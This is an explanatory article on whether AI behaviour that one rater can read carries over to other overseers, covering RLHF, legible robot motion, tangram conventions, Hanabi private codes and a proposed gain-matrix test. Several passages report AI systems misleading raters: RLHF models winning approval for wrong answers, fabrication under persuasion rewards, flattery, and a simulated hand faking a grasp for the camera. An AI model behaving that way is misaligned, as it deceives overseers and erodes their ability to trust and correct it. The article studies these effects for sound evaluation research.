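# Whether AI behaviour that one rater can read is readable to other overseers

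## Legibility, raters and overseers

In research on robots and AI systems, legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer what matters from a system's behaviour, such as which cup a robot arm is reaching for or whether a written solution to a maths problem is right. The observer can be a person or a computer program. Developers can train for legibility by having observers judge the system's behaviour and rewarding the behaviour they rate highly.

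The people who judge an AI system are rarely the people who later depend on it. A few people or models rate the system during training, but afterwards a nurse has to work next to a robot, or an engineer has to read code that a language model wrote. A rater is an observer whose judgements train or score the system. An overseer is an observer who must rely on the system's behaviour or act on it, whether or not they rated it in training. Many raters are contractors, who are paid by the task or hour to rate AI outputs under a developer's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work that the company gives to people from outside data platforms. Behaviour that is clear to such a contractor may not be clear to the nurse.

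### How training on ratings works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask raters which of two outputs is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgements and can score new outputs. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An automated judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's outputs, can replace the human raters. Lambert calls preference data a "proxy signal" because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an output.

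Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The formula has no term for who the rater is. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual pipeline treats different annotators' judgements as interchangeable, so that one annotation per pair is enough.

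In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a model to write programs but had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. They observed that their raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This proxy reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, nearly as well as one human's ratings correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with human ratings at only 0.49. Because the proxy modelled the raters well, a model trained on it learned to satisfy the checks that raters make.

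### Predictable and legible motion

Robotics has the most exact account of legibility. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, start from the idea that people guess a work partner's movement when they know the goal, and guess the goal when they see the movement. They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently.

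Predictability and legibility can conflict in robot motion. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) compares predictable motion to the handwriting in a diary, which follows habit, and legible motion to the handwriting in a letter, which takes some effort so that a friend can read it. If two bottles stand close together, a straight reach is predictable, but for much of its length it could end at either bottle. A reach that first swings away from the wrong bottle looks a little odd but shows sooner which bottle the robot is reaching for. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a 2025 paper on people who supervise and correct robots, still uses the same two definitions.

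To put a number on legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa take the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$ after seeing the path up to time $t$, and average it over the whole path:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $\xi$ is the path, $S$ is its starting point, and $f(t)$ is a weight that is larger for earlier moments, such as $T - t$ for a movement lasting $T$ seconds. A path whose goal becomes clear only at the end scores low.

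The probability comes from a model of the observer, who expects the robot to move efficiently, at a low cost $C$. For each candidate goal, the model adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from there, then subtracts the lowest possible cost of reaching it from the start. The result is the detour the robot would be making if that were its goal. A goal's probability falls exponentially with its detour. If two goals were equally likely at first, the one whose detour is one unit larger becomes about 2.7 times less likely than the other.

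An invented example with three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1, shows how the score works. The middle columns show the probability the observer assigns to the true goal.

| Path and observer | Early (weight 3) | Middle (weight 2) | Late (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path, clear view | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Curved path, clear view | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Curved path, angle that hides the curve | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

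For the curved path with a clear view, the sum is (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.95) / 6 = 0.725. The robot makes the same movement in the last row, but that observer sees what looks like a straight reach and gets none of the improvement. A path's legibility score therefore depends on the observer. Some motion planners account for this. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes earlier work that computes legibility from the observer's viewpoint and allows for objects that block the view, and *Legibot* (2024) excludes from its score any part of the path outside the observer's field of view.

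Observers with the same view can still differ in what they expect. Dragan and Srinivasa tested their definitions on 432 people recruited online. Viewers did better with the legible path, averaging 6.75 on a scale that combined speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for the predictable path, though the effect was small. For HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, viewers did not find the supposedly predictable reach any more expected than the legible one. When the researchers asked five newcomers how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One expected it to move a single joint at a time, another to grasp the bottle from above, and a third to brace against the second object. Each of the five had a different $C$ in mind, and Dragan and Srinivasa attributed the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right $C$ for each observer.

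When Dragan and Srinivasa raised the computed legibility score by letting a simulated robot stray further from the efficient path, legibility as measured with viewers rose at first and then stopped rising. In a follow-up, people who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than people who saw a moderate one. They were also more likely to think that the robot was heading for neither object, a possibility the formula did not include.

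### Other things called legibility

Research on language models has adopted the word "legibility" and broadened its meaning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, complain that earlier work defines it inconsistently, and at least three meanings need to be kept apart.

For Dragan and Srinivasa, legibility means that an observer can tell what the agent is trying to do. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use the word for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check", so that a reader accepts right solutions and rejects wrong ones (completeness and soundness in proof systems). The reasoning need not show how the model arrived at the solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained against small automated verifiers as stand-ins for people, then tested people as well. A follow-up,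 *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), did not test legibility with people, so its results cover only automated verifiers.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, from 0 to 4 according to whether a person could follow it. They state that the score does not measure quality or correctness. Confused reasoning that takes wrong paths can get full marks if a reader can follow it.

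A model's reasoning can be rated highly readable and still help weaker models less than other models' reasoning does. Emmons and colleagues' automated judge gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 99.7% of the available marks for readability and 96.7% on a separate scale for whether all the necessary steps were there. Roytburg and colleagues gave growing portions of its reasoning to much weaker models and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B ranked eleventh of twelve. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used mostly different problems and a low rank doesn't mean that the reasoning gave no help. Still, Emmons and colleagues' judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model that may not notice when a step that a weaker reader needs is missing.

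Approval differs from all of these because it is only a favourable rating, which a rater may give without understanding the behaviour. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

### From the rater to the overseer

Suppose that tuning has gone well and the rater now gives the system's behaviour high marks. To conclude that an overseer will understand the behaviour too, one needs four premises:

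1. The rater understood the behaviour and did not merely approve of it.
2. The rating measures that understanding repeatably.
3. Training improved features that any reader can use.
4. The overseer resembles the rater in knowledge, time and viewpoint.

What the training improved determines how similar the rater and overseer must be for the argument to hold. If anyone can read the new features, the two need little in common. An overseer almost identical to the rater could read even features that nobody else understands.

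Raters may approve of more answers even when they fail to understand them. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models were small by current standards, so the effects may differ in size for current models, but the incentive to win approval does not depend on model size. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts a reader's beliefs substantially increases misaligned strategies, including fabrication.

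Ratings may also be too unstable to measure understanding. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, which flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose between two AI responses and then justify their choice, but on some trials secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some even praised the rejected response. They could still have had a sound preference before the swap, so this result bears more on how firmly raters hold their judgements than on whether they would repeat them.

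A rater who understands an AI's behaviour perfectly, and consistently says so, may still be reading something that others cannot. For example, a rater might learn over several weeks that a robot's short pause means a left turn, and so rate pausing highly, though a newcomer would not know what the pause meant. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) offers a hint of this. A model learned to write reasoning for a panel of three other models, and the gains in accuracy and in use of its own stated reasoning disappeared when it trained against one listener at a time instead. This is suggestive at most, because neither measure shows whether a stranger could read the reasoning.

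Whether an overseer can read an AI's behaviour also depends on the overseer's knowledge and attention. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a physician who explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and in more technical terms to a colleague. A rater with the colleague's training would be a poor judge of what the patient can follow. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies people passing robots in hallways, where, according to the title, distraction changes the effects of legible motion. When scoring written reasoning, Emmons and colleagues assume that the first person to monitor a model's output wrote the prompt, and they mark reasoning down if it is in a different language from the prompt. An overseer who reads the logs a month later did not write the prompt and may not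 know its language.

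## Signals anyone can read and signals learned with one observer

When a robot arm swings away from the wrong cup early in its reach, anyone with a clear view can guess where it is heading, but a pause before a left turn helps only people who have learned what the pause means.

Observers can interpret the swing without earlier contact with the agent, which makes it a generic signal. The pause is a learned signal because it informs a particular observer through a history or peculiarity that others do not share.

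To make the distinction exact, choose a measure $m$, such as how often an observer names the right cup halfway through the reach, and a population $P$ of people who have never met the robot. Tuning changes the robot's behaviour from $b_0$ to $b_1$. Write $m_P$ for the population's average result, $m_r$ for the rater's result at the start, and $m_{r'}$ for the same rater's result after weeks of contact. The rise in the rater's score then splits into three parts:

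$$
\begin{aligned}
m_{r'}(b_1)-m_r(b_0) ={}& \underbrace{[m_P(b_1)-m_P(b_0)]}_{\text{generic}} \\
&+ \underbrace{[m_r(b_1)-m_r(b_0)]-[m_P(b_1)-m_P(b_0)]}_{\text{the rater's peculiarities}} \\
&+ \underbrace{[m_{r'}(b_1)-m_r(b_1)]}_{\text{history}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The generic part is what an average newcomer would gain too. Peculiarities and history together make up the learned part.

### How one observer comes to read more than others

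A learned signal can arise when the agent adapts to the observer. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) notes that observers differ in how they expect a robot to move, and proposes that the robot learn from demonstrations by the person who will watch it. This should work well for the person who gave the demonstrations, but the robot may still surprise people who expect something else.

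Readability can also arise because the observer learns the agent's habits. Dragan asks whether the robot could teach the observer what to expect, and calls this familiarisation. The robot need not change. A nurse who has watched the same robot arm for a month may know that its elbow rises before it reaches left, although nobody designed that movement as a signal.

In a convention, the robot and the rater both change. The robot starts to pause before left turns, the rater works out what the pause means and rewards it, and the pause becomes more regular. A different robot and rater might have settled on pausing before right turns.

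An invented example shows why a rise in one rater's score is not enough to distinguish these cases. The percentages are how often each person names the right cup halfway through the reach.

| What changed during tuning | Rater | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot swings wider of the wrong cup | 60% → 80% | 60% → 80% |
| The robot tilts its wrist, which this rater happens to watch | 60% → 80% | 60% → 60% |
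| The robot moves as before, but the rater has learned its habits | 60% → 80% | 60% → 60% |
| The robot pauses before left reaches, and the rater has learned why | 60% → 80% | 60% → 60% |

A developer who sees only the rater's score can't tell why the rater can read the robot, and the reason matters when somebody else takes over. If the rater learned the robot's habits by spending time with it, a newcomer can do the same, as long as those habits don't change. If the robot's signals follow a convention, a manual can explain it. But if the robot has adapted to what one person happens to look at, or to what only that person knows, the newcomer may have no easy way to catch up.

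### What outsiders understand of a pair's shorthand

Psychologists study conventions with a game in which one player, the director, describes an abstract figure and another, the matcher, picks it out of a set. The figures are tangrams, which are made of simple shapes and have no agreed names. The descriptions get shorter as the players repeat the same set. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that human pairs started out using about 20 words per figure and choosing correctly 81% of the time. By the fifth round, they used 6 words and chose correctly 93% of the time.

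Directors seem to know that the shorthand is specific to the pair, because they return to longer descriptions when they get a new partner. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, call this audience design. Speakers design each utterance for particular listeners, and those listeners interpret it on the assumption that it was designed for them.

Schober and Clark (1989) tested how much a third person understands of such a conversation. A director told a matcher how to arrange twelve tangrams, over several rounds, while an overhearer tried to do the same task from the same words. If the words carried all the information, the overhearer should have done as well as the matcher. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this experiment and later ones like it, overhearers did worse than matchers but far better than chance.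 Schober and Clark's overhearers did better if they heard the whole game than if they came in at the third round.

There are at least two possible reasons for the gap. An overhearer who comes in late has missed how a long description became a short one, and even one who has been there from the start cannot interrupt. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how a matcher may offer another phrasing or ask for a repeat, and how the director then adds information until they agree. These exchanges clear up the matcher's misunderstandings but not the overhearer's. According to *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), the people in a conversation build understanding together, while overhearers get only the result. Someone who reads the logs of an AI system's work with its user is in the overhearer's position.

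In one experiment, Boyce and colleagues tested how well outsiders could understand transcripts from 40 earlier games. They showed 60 people the transcripts in random order, without the rest of the conversation, and asked them to pick which of twelve figures was being described. The outsiders were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing. The transcripts came from the first and last rounds, and the last-round shorthand was only a little harder to understand. Accuracy depended more on the figure than on the reader.

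For a second experiment, Boyce and colleagues chose ten games with unusually strong private shorthand. About half of the 196 outsiders read all the descriptions from one game in their original order, and the rest read them shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, and having been a player in the game multiplied them by a further 4.35. A reader who would get 60% right from the shuffled transcripts would get roughly 77% with the order restored and 94% as a player. Knowing the history therefore closed part of the gap between outsiders and players, but having played helped more. They warn that the original players may have done better simply because they tried harder.

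The outsiders also improved with practice, whichever order they saw. Their odds of being right rose by about 2% with each description, or roughly fourfold over all 72. They were told after every choice whether it was right, and all their descriptions came from one group, so they probably both learned that group's terms and got better at the puzzle. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but it suggests that a person who rates the same system for an afternoon can quickly become familiar with it.

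Outsiders could read much of what looked like private language. To find out why, Boyce and colleagues compared each description with those other groups had used. Outsiders were more likely to pick the right figure when the description was closer in meaning to what other groups said, and this relationship was strongest for descriptions from the last round. The analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it fits with how the names come about. A pair that calls a figure "the ice skater" has made an arbitrary choice among several possible names, but a stranger can still see that the figure looks a bit like an ice skater.

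CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, chose correctly 31% of the time when it saw each description in isolation. Adding a small classifier trained on other descriptions from the same collection of games raised this to 55%. The 31% is the better estimate of how well this model can do using ordinary associations between words and pictures, since the classifier could have learned habits that ran through the whole collection.

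### Isolated pairs and communities

The number of people who help form a convention seems to affect who can read it later. In *The fitness and functionality of culturally evolved communication systems*, Fay, Garrod and Roberts (2008) had people communicate by drawing. Some always worked with the same partner, while others interacted with various members of their community. The communities' drawings evolved into signs that were easier for individuals to learn and more efficient to decode, but the isolated pairs' drawings showed no such benefit.

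A plausible explanation is that members of a community keep using their signs with people who weren't there when the signs were invented. If only its two inventors understand a drawing, the next partner will ask for something clearer or draw something else. An isolated pair has no new partners to prompt these changes.

Other experiments give some support to this. Boyce and colleagues found that late descriptions from six-player games were easier for outsiders to understand than one would expect from two-player games, although group size had modest effects. In *Speakers' experiences and audience design* (2002), directors changed partners twice and adjusted their descriptions more at the second change than at the first, as if they had learned from the first newcomer what newcomers need. If tuning works in a similar way, a system rated by a changing group should acquire fewer private signals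 than a system rated by one person, even with the same number of ratings. However, this is an analogy from people drawing and talking, and a reward model that averages over raters does not produce requests for clarification.

### Agents trained with their own copies

Trained agents also form private conventions, often much more opaque ones. In self-play, an agent learns a cooperative task by practising with a copy of itself. Any code the two copies happen to share will raise their score, however odd it is.

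Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players have a limited supply of hints, about colour or number, to tell each other about their cards. One self-play agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "throw away your first card". An agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

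The researchers tested for such codes with a method called cross-play. They trained twelve agents independently with the same method, varying the random starting point and the design of the network, and then had every agent play with every other. They compared how well agents scored with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with partners from other runs (cross-play). A large gap means the agents rely on conventions shared only with their training partners.

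| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so nobody could tell from them which agents' scores would collapse with a new partner. The extra task, in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown, was meant to improve play. Hu and colleagues think it helped in cross-play because it encouraged agents to act on what the hints literally reveal about the cards.

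Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play as the remedy, and a game with ten levers illustrates the idea. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the 1-point levers, because its copy always pulls the same one. An agent from another run has probably settled on a different lever, in which case the pair scores nothing. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever, because it's the only one that two strangers can single out from the description of the game.

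Other-Play makes the agent find this out in training. It maximises the expected score when the partner plays the same strategy under a random relabelling $\phi$ of everything that is interchangeable:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies and $J$ is their shared score. In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine 1-point levers. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$, the expected score is $0.9q^2 + (1-q)^2/9$. This score is 0.11 if the players never pull that lever and 0.9 if they always do, so the agent learns to pull it.

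In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. Other-Play training swaps them at random, separately for each agent, so a code like "red means play your first card" stops working because the partner does not see red. Codes that treat all colours alike still work. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is just as private as the codes that Other-Play removes.

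Twenty people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. A good cross-play score with such similar agents therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can follow the agent.

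In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents from one team's code are too similar to stand in for agents that other teams would build. They varied technical details to make 22 versions of Other-Play for a different cooperative game, and discarded the 11 whose agents played poorly even with their own copies. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring for the standard cross-play test, but the study covered only one game, and every partner had still trained with Other-Play.

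Relabelling can remove a private code without replacing it with anything readable. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two agents have to choose the same card out of five, and no card stands out the way the 0.9 lever does. Self-play agents scored perfectly with their own partners and at chance with others. Other-Play agents scored at chance with both, because they had lost the private code and had no other way to coordinate.

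The researchers then gave each agent a map of where its partner's network was directing its attention, and trained the agents to focus on the same cards as their partners. These agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% of the time with partners from other runs. With the map but without the training that tied attention to the cards, the score fell back to chance. With that training but without the relabelling, the agents scored perfectly with their own partners and at chance with partners from other runs. Agents from different runs could therefore use the map only when training tied it to objects that both could see and also kept partners from using it for a private code.

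In a harder cooking game, their agents scored lower than self-play agents with their own partners (143 against 168) but higher with strangers (132 against 104). A developer who looked only at scores with the agents' own partners would have picked the agent that did worse with strangers. All the partners were AI agents, and Benintendi and colleagues leave open whether people could read the attention signal.

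Another approach is to reward agents for keeping their choices more random during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, enough added randomness makes every training run end in the same strategy, so agents do as well with strangers as with their own partners. It also reports the best cross-play result in Hanabi at the time. In the five-card game, though, no amount of added randomness that Benintendi and colleagues tried made strangers do better than chance. The two results are compatible because agents that all choose at random have no private conventions but also tell each other nothing.

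### Four hard cases

Dragan didn't program exaggerated gestures into the robot, although they look like a convention because animators teach them and actors use them on stage. The exaggeration emerged when the robot optimised its path for an observer who expects efficient movement. Anyone who expects efficiency and can see the detour can infer the robot's goal, even if they have never seen the robot before, because a detour to the left would waste effort if the goal were on the right. This fails when the exaggeration goes too far, and viewers of one such path began to think the robot was heading for neither object.

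A private code is the clearest example of a learned signal, but outsiders can sometimes read one even when it is meant to be secret. Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Schaefer in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from overhearers, who could often still work out what they were talking about. People who invent a code have to build it from something they both know, and others may know it too. The Hanabi agents didn't have this limit, because over millions of practice games they could come to attach any meaning to any hint.

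The simulated hand that Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained on human judgements of short video clips is harder to classify. It learned to place itself so that, from the camera's angle, it only seemed to grasp the object. The illusion depended on the raters' viewpoint, and someone looking from the side would have seen at once that the hand was holding nothing. But a hundred new raters watching the same video would probably have been fooled too, so the signal was generic among people who saw that video. Adding raters does not help if they all share the limitation that the system has exploited.

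Flattery works on raters who have no history with the agent, and it doesn't depend on a camera angle or anything else peculiar to one rater. Nearly everyone understands a compliment, and many people like an answer better for it. If $m$ is approval, flattery is a generic signal, and tuning for one rater's approval would raise other people's approval too. If $m$ is how often people can tell whether the answer is right, flattery doesn't raise it and may lower it. A signal can therefore be generic but uninformative, and agreement between raters who have never met is not evidence that any of them understood the answer. Experiments with paid raters can test whether training language models on approval raises approval without helping people tell whether answers are right.

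### No signal is readable to everyone

Arguably, all reading depends on shared background, so no signal is completely generic. The onlooker who understands the robot's detour assumes that robots avoid wasted effort. The stranger who finds "the ice skater" among the tangrams has to know English and have some idea of skating. *Grounding in communication* (1991) points out that even asking a question requires the other person to understand what the speaker meant, and that this understanding can never be perfect.

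This is right, and it is why the definition at the start of this section includes a population $P$. "Generic" is short for "generic for these observers", and it is a matter of degree. Boyce and colleagues measured 62% among English-speaking participants recruited online. With the same descriptions, the figure would presumably be close to chance among people who speak no English.

In the card game Hanabi, some partners can read an agent's hints better than others. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents in the three-player version scored 23.98 with their own copies, 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same method, and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, an agent trained to imitate human players. The agents' way of hinting stayed the same across these tests, but their partners had less and less in common with them.

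Members of a population can also share a background that outsiders lack, even if they have never met. Jones and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 play the tangram game with a copy of itself, under nearly the same instructions as the human players. These pairs started at 56% correct and reached 99%, better than pairs of people. Mixed pairs of one person and one GPT-5 started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry and kept its descriptions well over 50 words long.

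The researchers then instructed GPT-5 to write short descriptions with comparisons, as people do. Its messages became about as short as people's, and mixed pairs improved somewhat but were still clearly less accurate than human pairs. Since the players took turns describing, some errors must have come from GPT-5 misunderstanding people, so the scores don't isolate how readable its own descriptions were. They do show that a model's success with copies of itself is weak evidence that it will succeed with people.

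## How to test whether tuning for one rater carries over

To find out why a rater's score rose during training, a developer has to show the tuned system to people who did not tune it and know how well everyone could read the system before tuning.

### The gain matrix

The full test has four steps:

1. Recruit observers from one population and choose at random which of them will be raters.
2. Measure how well each observer reads the untuned system.
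3. Make a copy of the system for each rater and tune it on that rater's judgements alone, keeping the tasks and the amount of training the same.
4. Show every copy to every rater, and to newcomers who have never seen the system.

Write $m_j(b_i)$ for observer $j$'s score on the copy tuned for rater $i$, and $m_j(b_0)$ for the same observer's score on the untuned system. The gain is the difference:

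$$G(i,j) = m_j(b_i) - m_j(b_0)$$

Subtracting each observer's own starting score keeps a weak reader from looking like a failure of transfer. The transfer ratio compares the gains of other observers with the gains of the raters the copies were for:

$$T = \frac{\text{mean of } G(i,j) \text{ for } j \neq i}{\text{mean of } G(i,i)}$$

Here are invented gains for three raters and a group of newcomers.

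| Copy tuned for | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | **0.22** | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Rater B | 0.18 | **0.20** | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rater C | 0.09 | 0.11 | **0.18** | 0.08 |

The raters gained 0.20 on average with their own copies and 0.15 with each other's, so the transfer ratio among raters is 0.75. Newcomers gained 0.14, a ratio of 0.70. The newcomers' ratio is the better guide to an overseer with no experience of the system, because all three raters have spent weeks with copies that started out identical and probably share some habits. Transfer also varied by copy. Most of A's gain with A's copy carried over to newcomers, but less than half of C's gain with C's copy did.

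The ratio can mislead when the raters themselves gained little. If their average gain is 0.02, a small measurement error can move the ratio from 0 to 2. The ratio can also exceed 1 because the raters were nearly perfect at the start and had little room to improve. The gains should therefore appear next to the ratio.

The score $m$ has to measure how well raters can read the behaviour, not how much they like it, or the matrix will show only whether approval carries over. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) describes a suitable measure for robot motion: stop the movement partway, ask people to guess the goal, and take the share who guess correctly. Wallkotter and colleagues also point out that studies usually compare two movements between one pair of points, which gives little evidence about the rest of the robot's workspace. A gain matrix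 needs a range of tasks for the same reason.

Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, tested close to a full matrix of target seats and viewing seats. They planned a robot waiter's path for each of five seats at a restaurant table, added a baseline path, and filmed all six from every seat. With two possible destinations, that made 60 videos, which they showed in random order to 300 people. Everyone watched from every seat, so differences in skill between people could not explain differences between seats. But the experiment tests transfer between viewpoints rather than between raters, because the planner used a model of each seat's field of view, not anyone's ratings. The baseline was also already a legible path, planned for an observer who can see the whole room, so gains over it measure what aiming at one seat adds and exclude what ordinary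 legible motion had already achieved for everyone.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

Suppose that newcomers score 0.60 on the untuned system and 0.74 on the tuned one, while the raters, who also started at 0.60, now score 0.80 on their own copies. To explain the 0.06 gap between raters and newcomers, the developer needs watchers, who see the same outputs as a rater, in the same order and for the same length of time, but give no feedback, much like the overhearers in the tangram experiments. Suppose the watchers score 0.78.

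| Part of the gain | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | newcomers on tuned − newcomers on untuned | 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14 |
| Exposure | watchers − newcomers, both on tuned | 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04 |
| Rater-specific | raters − watchers, both on tuned | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 |

An overseer can expect the 0.14 on the first day and the 0.04 after some weeks of watching, but may never get the last 0.02, because it depends on who the rater is or on having given the feedback.

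The exposure part still combines general practice with familiarity with the tuned system. Someone who checks maths solutions for three weeks gets better at checking any maths solution, whether or not the system changes. To separate the two effects, a fourth group should spend the same three weeks on the untuned system's outputs and only then judge the tuned ones. If this practised group scores 0.77, then 0.03 of the exposure part comes from general practice and only 0.01 from getting to know the tuned system's habits. The practised group should also judge fresh untuned outputs. A score of 0.63 there would mean that tuning helped them by 0.14, as much as it helped newcomers, and that the effects of practice and tuning add up.

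The rater-specific part is the easiest to get wrong. With a single rater and a single watcher, a difference of 0.02 could mean that the rater learns faster. Subtracting starting scores doesn't fix this, because two people with the same starting score can improve at different rates. If the developer randomly assigns who rates and who watches, and averages over many pairs, fast learners should be raters about as often as watchers. The average difference then reflects the advantage of having the system tuned to oneself, plus whatever people learn by giving feedback.

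Newcomers who have judged the untuned system are no longer quite new when they judge the tuned one. The simplest solution is to randomly assign each newcomer only one version and compare the groups' averages.

### Order, blinding, time and tasks

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write maths solutions that small verifiers could check. In their pilot, ten people judged solutions over a month, starting with those from the earliest rounds of training. Because of this order, a change in their accuracy could have come from the model's training, practice or fatigue, and the researchers mark every pilot result as potentially flawed. For the main experiment, they assigned solutions at random to 75 contractors and limited each person to four hours in total. They also did not tell the contractors which judgements were right, so nobody could learn the model's habits from feedback.

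They then dropped four contractors whose accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing. This removes people who weren't trying, but it may also remove people who tried and couldn't follow the solutions, whose failure is evidence about legibility. Screening observers on a separate task beforehand avoids the problem.

Observers should not know which version they are judging, or they may give the tuned one the benefit of the doubt. Whoever decides the correct answers should be blind too. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026), one author checked an automated judge's verdicts on citations by labelling 48 examples without seeing what the judge had decided. It is harder to blind a rater to the copy tuned for them, because after weeks of training they will probably recognise its style.

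Everyone also needs the same time limit. Without one, an observer can make up for an unclear solution by reading it twice, and accuracy will not show the difference in clarity. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds per solution and told the contractors that they might not finish reading. Their result therefore applies to overseers under similar time pressure, and someone with much more time might do equally well with either version.

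The tasks should be new to the system and the same for all observers. Lumer and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite a research agent's instructions, guided by one of four versions of an automated scorer, and then rescored all the results with a single fixed version. Their "gaming gap" is the gain under the guiding scorer minus the gain under the fixed scorer. But they measured the first gain on the 24 tasks used to pick the best instructions and the second on 120 new tasks, so the gap reflects the change of tasks as well as the change of scorer.

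Training results also depend partly on chance. When Lumer and colleagues repeated the same optimisation three times, varying only the random seed, the gain on new tasks ranged from 0.079 to 0.130. A developer who tunes one copy per rater could easily mistake random variation of that size for a difference between raters, so it helps to tune two or three copies for each.

### Why the test needs wrong outputs

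If every solution in the test is right, an observer who accepts everything gets a perfect score. Suppose observers judge 100 right and 100 wrong solutions before tuning, and the same numbers afterwards. The table shows two ways their acceptance rate for right solutions could rise from 70% to 85%.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
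| Before tuning | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| After, if observers understand more | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| After, if observers just say yes more often | 85% | 45% | 70% |

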